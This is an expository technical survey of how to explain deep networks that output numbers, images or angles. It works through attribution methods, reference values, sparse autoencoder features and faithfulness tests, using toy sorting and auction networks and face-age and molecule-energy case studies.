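# Interpreting learned transformations in deep networks that predict, restore and generate

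## What a learned transformation is and what it means to explain one

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by comparing the network's outputs with examples and correcting the errors little by little. Engineers choose the architecture, the data and the measure of error, but nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows. That rule is the network's *learned transformation*: a function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into an output $f(x)$. It is a chain of simpler functions, the layers,

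$$f(x) = f_L(\dots f_2(f_1(x))\dots),$$

and the same term covers the step from one layer's intermediate values (its *activations*) to the next layer's. A typical layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function. One simple and common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero.

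Explaining a learned transformation means giving an account of its computation that is short enough to read and accurate enough to rely on. The weights alone don't provide this, even though anyone who has them can compute every output exactly. An explanation can be local, covering a single input, or global, covering the whole function.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) observe in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that much of the work on explaining networks has concentrated on classifiers. A classifier takes an input such as a photograph, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) describes the usual way to explain a classifier, which is to compare the photograph with an uninformative reference image, such as an all-black one, and divide the difference in one class score among the pixels.

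Many networks output something other than a label. Some output a number, such as the age of the person in a photograph. Others output an image with the noise removed, or a forecast of the atmosphere six hours from now. Text is a borderline case. A language model picks each token (a word or a piece of one) from a fixed vocabulary, so each step is a classification, but a reader usually wants an explanation of the whole passage, which takes many steps to produce.

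### What changes without classes

A classifier has a decision boundary, where its output changes from "cat" to "not a cat". *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) describes this boundary as the natural reference point for an explanation, because the class score is zero there and the explanation accounts for the distance from zero. A predicted temperature of 12 degrees has no such boundary, so someone has to choose a value to compare it with, as in "why 12 and not 8?", and the explanation depends on that choice.

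Magnitude and sign also matter when a network predicts a quantity. For a photograph of a cat, knowing which pixels counted most is often enough, and benchmarks for classifier explanations usually test only that ranking. A predicted temperature has a unit, and a useful explanation gives each contribution in that unit, for example that the southerly wind added three degrees and the cloud cover subtracted one. A method that reports only the size of each influence would show that wind and cloud mattered but not which raised the temperature and which lowered it, so a forecaster could not use it.

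The third change is the number of outputs. A cleaned image has one output value per pixel, so possibly millions of them, while most attribution methods can explain only one number at a time. This change takes the most mathematics to handle.

### The Jacobian and the scalar target

A network small enough to work through by hand will serve for the rest of this section. It receives two positive temperature readings, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs the higher one followed by the lower one. Three hidden units do the work, where the superscript plus stands for ReLU:

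$$a = (x_1+x_2)^+,\quad b = (x_1-x_2)^+,\quad c = (x_2-x_1)^+$$

$$\text{higher} = \tfrac12(a+b+c),\qquad \text{lower} = \tfrac12(a-b-c)$$

Letzgus and colleagues use the first of these output formulas to write the maximum of two numbers as a network. For readings of 3 and 1 degrees, the hidden units take the values 4, 2 and 0, and the outputs are 3 and 1.

The *Jacobian* is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, at one particular input:

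$$J_{ij}(x) = \frac{\partial f_i(x)}{\partial x_j}$$

At the input (3, 1) the Jacobian of the sorting network is

$$J(3,1)=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad\text{and at } (1,3)\text{ it is}\quad J(1,3)=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the first case the network copies its input, and in the second it swaps the two values. Each matrix describes the transformation only near its own input, and the sorting appears in how the matrix changes from one input to another. Because this network has no biases, multiplying the Jacobian by the input gives the output exactly, $J(x)\,x = f(x)$. This equality generally fails for networks with biases.

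For a network that turns one million-pixel image into another, the Jacobian has a million times a million entries. Researchers therefore look at one row (how a single output responds to all the inputs), look at one column (how all the outputs respond to a single input), or first reduce the output to a single number, the *scalar target*. Higgs and colleagues describe the target as one output element or any differentiable combination of several, such as the mean temperature over a region. Researchers can instead explain each output separately and add up the results, but this takes a lot of computation when the output is large, and the sum loses the sign of each result if it uses absolute values, as it often does.

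The choice of target can hide what one wants to explain. If the target is the sum of the sorting network's two outputs, the higher and the lower reading, then it equals $x_1+x_2$. The gradient is (1, 1) at every input and contains no information about the sorting.

The problem is subtler when the output is a direction or an angle. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (Bin Zaqy and Bent, 2026) studies networks that predict where a person is looking, what time of day it is, or how an object is oriented. Such a network outputs a vector $z$, which a fixed decoder $\pi$ turns into the prediction, for example by keeping the direction of $z$ and discarding its length. Suppose a network computes $z = e^{b}(\sin a, \cos a)$ from two inputs $a$ and $b$. The predicted angle depends only on $a$, since $b$ changes only the length of $z$. But if the attribution target is the sum of the two coordinates of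 $z$, $b$ receives credit for changing that sum even though it cannot affect the prediction.

Their remedy is to differentiate through the decoder. By the chain rule the derivative of the whole prediction is $D\pi(z)\cdot Df(x)$, and for a decoder that normalises length

$$D\pi(z) = \frac{1}{\lVert z\rVert}\left(I - pp^{\top}\right),\qquad p = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The factor in brackets removes any change along $z$ itself and keeps the changes that turn it. One might hope to get the same result more cheaply, with a single number that ignores length. Bin Zaqy and Bent prove that this cannot fully work: for vectors of any given length, every smooth scalar target has at least two points at which a small turn, in whatever direction, leaves it unchanged to first order. An explanation based on that target goes blind there.

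### Four attribution methods on one example

An *attribution* gives each input a score for its contribution to a scalar target. The four methods below are common in the literature on networks that predict numbers. In each case the target is the higher of the two readings, the input is (3, 1), and the output to explain is 3 degrees.

**Gradient times input** multiplies each input by the derivative of the target with respect to it:

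$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

For a linear model, this product is exactly what the input adds to the output. For any other model, it is an approximation based on the slope at one point. In the example, the slopes are 1 and 0, so the attributions are 3 and 0. The method fails when the function is flat at the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the case $f(x)=1-(1-x)^+$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so the only input receives an attribution of 0 even though the output is 1. The attributions can also be too large. For $f = x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), each input receives 1, so the two attributions sum to twice the output.

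**Integrated gradients**, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along a straight line. The line runs from a *baseline* $x'$, the input that stands for "nothing here", to the actual input:

$$R_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

A computer approximates the integral with about 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. In the previous example, the input now receives its full credit of 1 despite the flat stretch, because the line also crosses the part where the function rises. For the sorting network with baseline (0, 0), the first reading is higher along the whole line, so the result is again 3 and 0.

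The attributions depend heavily on the baseline. With (0, 2) as the baseline, the second reading is higher for the first half of the line and the first reading is higher for the second half. The attributions become $3\times\tfrac12 = 1.5$ and $-1\times\tfrac12=-0.5$. They now explain why the output is 3 rather than 2. The second score is negative because the second reading fell from 2 to 1, which on its own lowers the output. Both sets of attributions are correct, but they explain changes from different baselines, so a reader needs to know the baseline to interpret them.

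**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a joint profit among players. The method adds the inputs one at a time to a baseline, in every possible order, and averages the change that each input makes when its turn comes:

$$R_i = \sum_{S\,\not\ni\, i}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}})-f(x_S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of inputs, $S$ runs over the subsets that leave out input $i$, and $x_S$ is the input with everything outside $S$ set to the baseline. With baseline (0, 0), the first reading raises the output from 0 to 3 if it is added first and from 1 to 3 if it is added second, an average increase of 2.5. The second reading raises the output from 0 to 1 if it is added first and leaves it at 3 if it is added second, an average increase of 0.5.

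So the runner-up gets some credit here, because it would have set the output if the other reading had been absent. Integrated gradients gives it none. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case, the minimum of two numbers, and concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

Exact Shapley values require a lot of computation because the number of subsets doubles with every added input. Letzgus and colleagues put the practical limit for exact values at about 15 to 20 inputs; beyond that, researchers sample or use special properties of the model. Another difficulty is that removing an input may create a combination that never occurs. If both thermometers hang on the same wall, for instance, one may never read zero while the other reads 3. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish two ways to handle this. One is to accept the artificial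 input as a deliberate intervention on the network, and the other is to average over the values that the missing reading plausibly takes when the other is 3. The two methods give different attributions whenever inputs depend on each other.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) works on the network's internal structure. It starts with the output and hands it back layer by layer, with what *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) describes as a local redistribution rule for each neuron. In its basic form, unit $k$ passes its relevance $R_k$ down to the units $j$ below it in proportion to what each of them contributed:

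$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}\,R_k,\qquad z_{jk}=a_j w_{jk}$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ and $w_{jk}$ the weight that connects the two. In the example, the output of 3 consists of 2 from hidden unit $a$, 1 from $b$ and nothing from $c$. Unit $a$ received 3 and 1 from the two readings, so it splits its 2 into 1.5 and 0.5. Unit $b$ received 3 and −1, which sum to 2, so it splits its 1 into 1.5 and −0.5. The totals are 3 and 0, the same as for gradient times input. Sarpong and Commey record that the two methods coincide in general on ReLU networks without biases.

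LRP is a family of rules, and the choice of rule changes the result. The α1β0 rule passes relevance only along positive contributions. Unit $b$ then passes all its relevance to the first reading, and the result is 2.5 and 0.5. A less extreme rule multiplies every positive weight by $1+\gamma$ before computing the shares; with $\gamma=1$ the result is 2.7 and 0.3. Higgs and colleagues warn that rules favouring positive contributions suit a classifier, where one looks for evidence supporting a class, but can distort a forecast in which opposing influences balance.

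| Method | Baseline | First reading (3) | Second reading (1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | none chosen | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 2) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley values | (0, 0) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| LRP, basic rule | none chosen | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | none chosen | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

Because LRP follows the internal wiring, it can give different answers for two networks that compute the same function. The higher of two positive readings can also be computed as $(x_2)^+ + (x_1-x_2)^+$. On this smaller network, the positive-only rule gives 2 and 1 instead of 2.5 and 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a defect because the prediction hasn't changed, and they made invariance to the implementation one of the two axioms behind integrated gradients. Someone who wants to know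 how this particular network reaches its output might disagree, but the explanation would then describe the wiring, and retraining the network could change it.

### Conservation

The last column of the table shows the property that makes attributions usable as amounts. *Conservation*, which many authors call completeness, means that the attributions add up to the quantity explained:

$$\sum_i R_i = f(x)\quad\text{or, with a baseline,}\quad \sum_i R_i = f(x)-f(x')$$

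Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy conservation for any baseline. LRP satisfies it layer by layer as long as no relevance is assigned to the biases. Gradient times input satisfies it only in special cases, such as the bias-free sorting network. Sundararajan and colleagues call the property clearly desirable when people use the output's numerical value, as with a model that sets insurance premiums. Conservation then divides the whole premium among the factors that determine it.

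An early definition, in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), requires conservation and also that no relevance be negative. This is a sensible way to show where the evidence for a class score lies, but when the output is a temperature, it rules out any factor that makes the forecast colder.

Conservation is weak evidence that the shares are right because, as Letzgus and colleagues note, anyone can rescale an arbitrary set of scores until it sums to the output.

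### Features and interventions

Attribution to the inputs doesn't explain what happens in the network's intermediate layers. Single units in those layers are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things. To get around this, researchers train an auxiliary network called a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) on a layer's activations. It represents each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, usually one with many more directions than the layer has units.

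In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, developed for language models, an encoder scores every direction in the dictionary, a step called TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from what remains:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

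Here $x$ is the activation vector and no longer the network's input, $b$ is a constant offset, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$. Earlier versions kept the scores sparse by penalising their size, which also shrank all of them. Fixing $k$ removes the need for this penalty.

Suppose a layer of a weather model has two units and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), active in rain; (0, 1), active in wind; and (0.6, 0.8), active in storms. Let the offset be zero, let the encoder use the same three directions, and let $k=1$. The activation (3, 4) gets the scores 3, 4 and 5. Only the highest score is kept, and five times (0.6, 0.8) reconstructs (3, 4) exactly. Someone looking only at the units would have seen that both were active and might have reported rain and wind. The activation (4, 4) gets the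 scores 4, 4 and 5.6, and its reconstruction is (3.36, 4.48), which leaves a remainder of length 0.8. The layer passes on this remainder too, but the dictionary doesn't describe it.

Each direction in the dictionary is a *feature*, though researchers also use the word for any internal quantity to which they assign a meaning. The autoencoder supplies only the direction. A person or another model gives it a name, such as "storm", after looking at the inputs that activate it most, and such names tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" fits all of those cases, so it seems correct, but it also fits many sentences in which the feature is inactive.

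A good reconstruction also does not prove that the directions mean anything. With an unlimited dictionary and $k=1$, an autoencoder could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each one its own entry, without revealing any structure.

For this reason Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, build a causal condition into their definition: a feature must predict the presence of a concept and also influence the behaviour that goes with it. Establishing the second part takes an *intervention*, a deliberate change to an input or an internal activation, followed by a look at the output. In the toy example one could set the storm score from 5 to 0, rebuild the activation, run the rest of the network and see whether the forecast loses its storm. Barez and colleagues write the size of the effect as

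$$s(S,x) = M\big(f(x)\big)-M\big(f(x_{[S\leftarrow \tilde h]})\big),$$

where $S$ is the component under study, $\tilde h$ the value that replaces its activation, and $M$ a number that measures the behaviour of interest. The measure $M$ plays the same role as the scalar target above, and the same caution applies to it. A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it damages the behaviour. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is replaced, and a component can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

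An intervention of this kind establishes a cause inside the network, but it does not show whether the forecast model's storm feature corresponds to anything that causes storms in the atmosphere.

### By design or post hoc, and the forms an explanation takes

All the methods so far are *post hoc*, meaning that they analyse a trained network without changing it. Engineers can instead aim for interpretability *by design*, building the network so that its parts have known meanings before training starts. Linear regression is the extreme case, since its coefficients are its explanation. According to Letzgus and colleagues, the main attraction of post hoc methods is that one can pick the most accurate model first and explain it later. However, the explanation is then separate from the model and may not match it. Built-in structure reduces that risk, but only for the parts of the network it constrains.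 If a block of a forecasting network is labelled "trend" but its weights are free to produce any curve, the label may not describe what the block computes.

Explanations of learned transformations come in a handful of forms:

- An attribution map shows the contribution of every input to one scalar target, often as a heatmap laid over an image or a map of the globe.
- A local filter is a row of the Jacobian read as a set of weights. It gives the weighted sum of nearby input pixels that produces one output pixel, for this image only.
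- A named component is a part of the network with a fixed job, such as the seasonal part of a forecast or one step of a known algorithm.
- A feature is an internal direction with a meaning attached.
- A graph of features shows which features influence which others on the way to an output. Researchers often compute it on a *replacement model*, a more readable model that they train to imitate parts of the original.
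- A formula is a short equation that reproduces what the network, or one part of it, computes.
- A counterfactual is the smallest change to the input that would alter the output in a stated way. For the sorting network: to raise the higher reading from 3 to 4, raise the first thermometer by one degree.

Unlike a heatmap, a formula can be used in place of the network on new inputs. But a heatmap takes seconds to make for a network of almost any size, while a large image model may have no formula short enough to read.

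### Faithfulness and how to test it

An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it matches what the network computes, which is different from looking sensible. Higgs and colleagues point out that an explanation can agree with everything a scientist already believes and still misdescribe the model, and that experts may disagree about what looks reasonable.

The most common check for attributions is the *deletion test*. The tester removes inputs in order of attributed importance, highest first, usually by setting them to a neutral value, and measures how fast the output changes. The *insertion test* starts from a neutral input and restores the inputs in the same order. If the ranking is good, the output should change early in both tests. The area under the curve of output against the number of inputs removed or restored gives a single score. In the sorting network, deleting the first reading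 and then the second takes the higher output from 3 to 1 to 0. Deleting them in the opposite order leaves it at 3 until the last step.

The test needs some adapting for outputs other than class scores. Removing an input with a negative contribution should raise the output, so a drop in score is no longer the right criterion. Bin Zaqy and Bent rank pixels by the absolute value of their attribution and measure how far the prediction moves, using a distance suited to the type of output. For example, a predicted time that changes from 23:50 to 00:10 has moved by twenty minutes, though subtraction would give 23 hours and 40 minutes.

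One known weakness of the deletion test is that it depends only on how the attributions rank the inputs. The attributions (3, 0) and (2.5, 0.5) rank the two readings identically, so they get the same score, even though they differ by half a degree, which a user of a numerical prediction might care about. A stricter measure that Sarpong and Commey describe, *infidelity*, is the average squared difference between the change in output that the attributions predict for a perturbation and the change that occurs. In the example, the tester can remove the first reading, the second, or both. The scores (3, 0) predict changes of 3, 0 and 3, the scores (2.5, 0.5) predict 2.5, 0.5 and 3, and the true changes are 2, 0 and 3. The squared errors sum to 1 for the first set and 0.5 for the second. The result depends partly on which perturbations the tester chooses. For very small ones, only the first reading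 affects the output, and an explanation based on the gradient would score better.

The other, more serious weakness is that a photograph with a tenth of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical test they could think of separated the effects of the damaged input, a faulty network and a bad attribution, so they turned to axioms instead. One later answer, which Sarpong and Commey rate among the more defensible, is to retrain the network on data from which the supposedly important inputs are missing and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss when inputs are removed at random. This controls for the unfamiliarity of the inputs, but it takes a lot of computation and tests a different network from the one being explained.

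The cleanest checks of attribution methods need a task where the correct attribution is known in advance. Bin Zaqy and Bent construct images in which one half sets only the length of the output vector, so a method is wrong if it gives that half any credit for the predicted direction. Few real tasks allow this, but a physical system with known equations comes close. On such a system, the families of attribution methods can disagree measurably.

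## Explaining a predicted number: age from a photograph, energy of a molecule

When a network outputs a single number, that number can serve as the scalar target, but someone still has to choose a reference value to compare it with. At first, researchers mostly applied classifier methods unchanged, such as Shapley values for the predicted energy use of buildings and integrated gradients for predicted river flow. Letzgus and colleagues gave the founding account of how these methods should change. In their view, the explanation should have the same unit as the prediction, and the user should supply the reference value.

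### Units and reference values

Because of conservation, the attributions of a price in dollars are also in dollars. To keep these units, Letzgus and colleagues recommend explaining a network that predicts the original quantity. If a network predicts the logarithm of a price, its attributions add up to that logarithm. Converting them back gives factors to multiply, such as 1.2 for a good location, rather than dollar amounts. Standardising the prices to make training easier does not cause this problem if the output is rescaled afterwards.

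The argument for reference values starts with an auction in which two people bid 1,100 and 900 and the item sells for the higher bid. The function is therefore the maximum of two numbers, like the first output of the sorting network in the previous section. The baseline is no bids. The higher bidder raises the price by 1,100 if added first and by 200 if added second. The lower bidder raises it by 900 if added first and by nothing if added second. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 650 for the higher bidder and 450 for the lower.

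That is a fair answer to "why 1,100 and not 0?", since either person alone would have lifted the price far above zero. Now suppose that the seller values the item at 1,000 and won't sell for less. The seller wants to know who is responsible for the profit of 100, and the lower bidder had no part in it. With the reference value $\tilde y = 1000$, the function to explain is

$$g(x) = f(x)-\tilde y,\qquad\text{or, clipped at zero,}\qquad g^+(x)=\max\big(0,\,f(x)-\tilde y\big).$$

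The bid of 900 does not lift $g^+$ above zero on its own and adds nothing to the bid of 1,100. The bid of 1,100 adds 100 in either order. The Shapley values are now 100 for the bid of 1,100 and 0 for the bid of 900.

Simple arithmetic on the old answer does not produce the new one. Scaling 650 and 450 to sum to 100 gives 59 and 41, and subtracting 500 from each gives 150 and −50.

The seller could also turn the problem into classifying whether the price is above 1,000, and explain that classification. Letzgus and colleagues object that many functions share the same boundary. If $P$ is the price, $P^2/1000$ crosses 1,000 at the same point as $P$, but at a price of 1,100 it equals 1,210. An explanation of that function would distribute a profit of 210 instead of 100.

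### Building the reference value into the network

The difficulty with Shapley values and integrated gradients is choosing the baseline, which should be an input at which $g$ is zero. With no bids, $g$ is −1,000, so that input doesn't qualify. Many others do, but they give different answers. The Shapley values are 100 and 0 from a baseline of (1000, 900), but 150 and −50 from (900, 1000). A reference value therefore doesn't settle which baseline to use. One can average over many baselines, which takes more computation, or clip the function as above, which works only if the reference value lies between zero and the prediction.

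LRP needs no baseline, but it leaves biases unexplained. Subtracting 1,000 from the output changes only the bias of the last layer, so the attributions would stay the same. For the attributions to change, the internal activations have to change as well, and Letzgus and colleagues propose two ways to do this.

**Retraining** fits a second network $\hat g$ to the shifted function. Training minimises

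$$\sum_n \big(\hat g(x_n)-g(x_n)\big)^2$$

over those examples whose value of $g$ lies in a chosen band around the reference value. The easiest solution would be to lower the final bias by 1,000 and leave everything else alone, so the engineer freezes that bias at its old value and forces the earlier layers to adapt. Training should continue until the new network is as accurate as the old one. The danger is that it may reach the same predictions by other means. It could pick up an accidental cue that the original never used, or lose one that the original did use and that the explanation should have exposed.

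**Restructuring** rewrites the last layers without training and without changing the function. It requires a network that ends in a ReLU layer followed by a linear layer, as many image networks do. The sorting network has this form, and its first output is the auction price. For bids of 1,100 and 900, its hidden units are $a=2000$, $b=200$ and $c=0$. Each has a weight of one half in the price, so the sum unit $a$ contributes 1,000 and the difference unit $b$ contributes 100.

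The first step turns the reference value into a set of reference activations $\tilde a_j$ that would produce an output of 1,000. Many sets would do. The "flooding" rule subtracts the same amount $t$ from every activation, stops at zero, and adjusts $t$ until the output is right:

$$\tfrac12(2000-t)^+ + \tfrac12(200-t)^+ + \tfrac12(0-t)^+ = 1000 \;\Rightarrow\; t=100.$$

The reference activations are 1,900, 100 and 0. Subtracting them from the actual activations leaves 100, 100 and 0 to explain. After weighting, $a$ and $b$ contribute 50 each. The rule has subtracted most of the large activation, which encodes the general price level, so the difference between the bidders now makes up half of the total instead of a tenth.

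The next step deals with the fact that each unit is now a ReLU with a constant subtracted from it, and LRP has no rule for such a unit. An identity replaces it with three ordinary ReLUs:

$$z^+-\tilde a=(z-\tilde a)^+ + (-z)^+ - (-z+\tilde a)^+$$

Here $z$ is the value that enters the unit. For $a$, with $z=2000$ and $\tilde a=1900$, the three terms are 100, 0 and 0. The hidden layer triples in size, and LRP can run as usual.

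As a check, we can carry the example through to the bidders. In the original network, the LRP rule that follows only positive contributions assigns them 650 and 450. After restructuring, $a$ splits its 50 into 27.5 and 22.5, and $b$ passes all of its 50 to the higher bidder.

| Method | Higher bidder | Lower bidder | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, reference 0 | 650 | 450 | 1,100 |
| Shapley values, reference 1,000, clipped | 100 | 0 | 100 |
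| Reference 0 answer, rescaled | 59 | 41 | 100 |
| LRP after restructuring, positive contributions only | 77.5 | 22.5 | 100 |

Restructuring moves the answer about halfway from the rescaled one to the one the seller wanted. The choice of LRP rule still matters a great deal. Using the basic rule for the first layer of the same restructured network gives 302.5 and −202.5.

### Validation on small datasets

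Letzgus and colleagues tested both approaches on five datasets with 4 to 13 inputs, including an eight-bidder version of the auction, Boston house prices and diabetes progression. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units on each dataset. With so few inputs, they could compute Shapley values of the clipped function, which they treated as the correct answer. They measured error as the mean squared difference from those values, scaled so that random attributions with the correct sum have an error of 1.

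Overall, restructuring lowered the error by more than 22 percent and retraining lowered it by 17 percent, compared with rescaled LRP attributions. The reduction from restructuring ranged from about 15 percent on the auction data to 34 percent on the synthetic Friedman problem. Retraining lowered the error by only 3 percent on the Boston data.

These improvements are moderate, and some errors remained large. For the highest reference value on the Boston data, restructuring scored 0.61 and rescaling 0.83, so even the better method was more than halfway to random. The test also measures agreement with Shapley values, which are themselves an attribution method. Someone who thinks Shapley values give the lower bidder too much credit at reference 0 would not accept them as the standard.

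### Age from a photograph

Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for an image network, so Letzgus and colleagues had to judge the results by eye. They trained a network on about 20,000 photographs of faces to estimate age, restructured its last layers for reference values of 10, 40 and 80 years, and compared the heatmaps for three people, aged 1, 50 and 96.

With a reference age of 10, almost all of the 96-year-old's face counted as evidence of a higher age. With a reference of 80, mainly the area around the eyes did. The 50-year-old's face showed no strong evidence either way against a reference of 40, which would mean that the network detected nothing unusual for that age group. In the baby's picture, the hat became more important as the reference age rose, and the network seemed to treat it as a sign of age. Letzgus and colleagues suggest that the hat may resemble white hair.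 That is a plausible guess from three pictures, and editing the hat out of the photograph could have tested it.

A follow-up paper did run such a test. Letzgus, Müller and Montavon (2024), in *XpertAI*, split the predicted number into consecutive ranges and explained each range separately. With a range width of $\tau$, range number $m$ (counting from zero) receives the part of the output $y$ that falls inside it:

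$$z_m=\min\big(\max(y-m\tau,\,0),\,\tau\big),\qquad \sum_m z_m = y$$

In the auction with $\tau=1000$, the price of 1,100 splits into 1,000 and 100, and the upper part is the clipped function from before. The Shapley values split the same way. The first bidder's 650 splits into 550 and 100, and the second bidder's 450 splits into 450 and 0. A user can compute the explanations for all ranges once and then combine them to answer new questions.

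For the faces the network judged oldest, the heatmap for the range above 77 years was positive around the eyes and negative around the mouth. The ordinary heatmap had hidden this change of sign under strong positive evidence. To check this pattern, Letzgus and colleagues replaced each region with the same region of an average, and therefore younger, face. The younger eyes consistently lowered the predicted age, while the younger mouths raised it for many people, as expected from the negative attributions.

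In the same paper, Letzgus, Müller and Montavon also tested attributions against known power losses. A wind turbine loses power when it does not face the wind squarely, and they added losses of this kind to real turbine data, so they knew the size of each one. Ordinary LRP systematically overestimated the losses, while LRP applied to separate ranges of output came much closer on average. This is stronger evidence than the face heatmaps because it tests the size of the attributions, in the unit an operator would use.

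The choice of reference value can also change which input matters most. In an example with ratings of Spanish red wine, price was by far the most important input for a top-rated wine when the reference was zero, but it contributed almost nothing when the reference was other good wines.

### Energy of a molecule

In chemistry, the amounts have physical meaning. Letzgus and colleagues studied SchNet, a network that predicts properties of a molecule from its atoms and their positions. In their study, it predicted the energy needed to separate the molecule into single atoms. GNN-LRP, an extension of LRP for such networks, assigns relevance to walks, which are sequences of neighbouring atoms along which information travels through the layers. Adding up the relevance of the walks gives a contribution for each atom and each bond.

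A chemist would expect bonds to account for most of the energy, and double bonds for more than single ones. With a reference value of zero, the attributions increased with bond order, but the atoms received the largest share. Letzgus and colleagues then retrained the network with a new reference, the mean energy per atom in molecules with only single bonds. The two networks were about equally accurate, with average errors of 0.017 and 0.015 electronvolts. In the second network's heatmap of paracetamol, the double bond and the aromatic ring stood out, and the single bonds received little attribution.

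As a further check, Letzgus and colleagues stretched one molecule's carbon–oxygen bond by 0.4 ångströms, which should make it easier to pull apart. The original network's heatmap hardly changed, but in the retrained network, relevance dropped sharply around the stretched bond and became negative. They conclude that a suitable reference value helps a chemist find the part of a molecule responsible for a change in energy.

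The predictions cast doubt on this conclusion. The original network predicted that stretching the bond lowers the energy by 1.45 eV, and the retrained network predicted 2.46 eV. Stretching a bond doesn't change the number of atoms, so subtracting a reference value should not change the energy difference between the two structures. But the two predictions differ by about 1 eV, roughly sixty times the networks' average error.

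A likely reason is that the dataset contains only molecules in their relaxed state. Retraining constrained the new network to match the old one only on such molecules, so the two can differ on a distorted one. The clearer heatmap therefore explains a drop in energy 70 percent larger than the one the original network predicts, and it may be clearer partly because the drop is larger. Without the true energy of the stretched molecule, we can't tell which network's prediction is more accurate, but the second heatmap is not a reliable guide to how the original network works.

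Restructuring avoids this problem because it leaves the function unchanged, but Letzgus and colleagues did not use it on SchNet. XpertAI has the same problem when used with LRP, because it trains new upper layers to separate the ranges. This training switches off random units so that the new layers have to respond to missing information as the old ones do. According to the XpertAI paper, the substitute network needs careful training to preserve the original strategy. Comparing the original and substitute networks directly on the inputs to be explained takes little effort and would have exposed the discrepancy in the molecule study.

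Later work has used GNN-LRP to measure what networks learned about forces between atoms in molecules. *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks* (2024) defines the distance up to which a network treats two atoms as interacting, and how strongly surrounding atoms alter that interaction. *Peering inside the black box* (2024) applies the method to coarse-grained models, which merge groups of atoms into single particles and so depend heavily on interactions among three or more particles.

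*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) fixes the reference value instead of leaving it to the user. The method starts with a broad distribution of inputs and gradually narrows it around the actual input. For tabular data, Murphy and Shrestha build the starting distribution by recombining values from the training set. The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output over that distribution. They therefore always explain why a predicted price differs from that average, so a seller with a base price of 1,000 could not use them directly. However, the method depends less on a single path than integrated gradients does. When Murphy and Shrestha moved a bump in a test function across the straight line between baseline and input, far from the input, the attributions from integrated gradients changed substantially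 and those from their own method changed less.

### Editing a face until the predicted age changes

A counterfactual can also use a reference value, as the output that the changed input should produce. Adjusting a photograph's pixels along the gradient until the predicted age reaches, say, 80 years usually adds faint noise that changes the prediction but means nothing to a person. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (Ha and Bender, 2025) restricts the changes with a diffusion model, a network that has learned to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise a little at a time.

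One of the two versions, the pixel method, adjusts the image's pixels. Before the result goes to the age network, the diffusion model adds some noise and then removes it, which filters out patterns that don't occur in real photographs. At the end, the method keeps only the regions that changed most and blends their edges into the original.

The latent method uses a diffusion autoencoder, which splits an image into a short code $z$ for its overall content and a noise map for the fine detail. Only the code may change. Writing $r$ for the age network and $\hat x(z')$ for the image rebuilt from the new code $z'$, the method minimises

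$$\big(r(\hat x(z'))-\tilde y\big)^2+\lambda\,\lVert z'-z\rVert_1,\qquad \lambda=10^{-5},$$

where the second term keeps the new code near the old one. Both methods stop when the prediction is within 0.05 of the reference value, on a scale that maps all ages to numbers between 0 and 1.

Ha and Bender first tried a task with a known answer, in which a network estimates how red a small square is and the background is irrelevant. They then used celebrity portraits, setting a target age of 80 for young faces and 10 for old ones.

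| Measure | Pixel method | Latent method |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted change in the background of the red square (lower is better) | 0.012 | 0.032 |
| Edited faces that a recognition network matches to the original | 93.1% | 80.1% |
| Facial attributes changed, out of 40 | 2.68 | 3.61 |
| Disagreement with a second age network (lower is better) | 0.260 | 0.184 |

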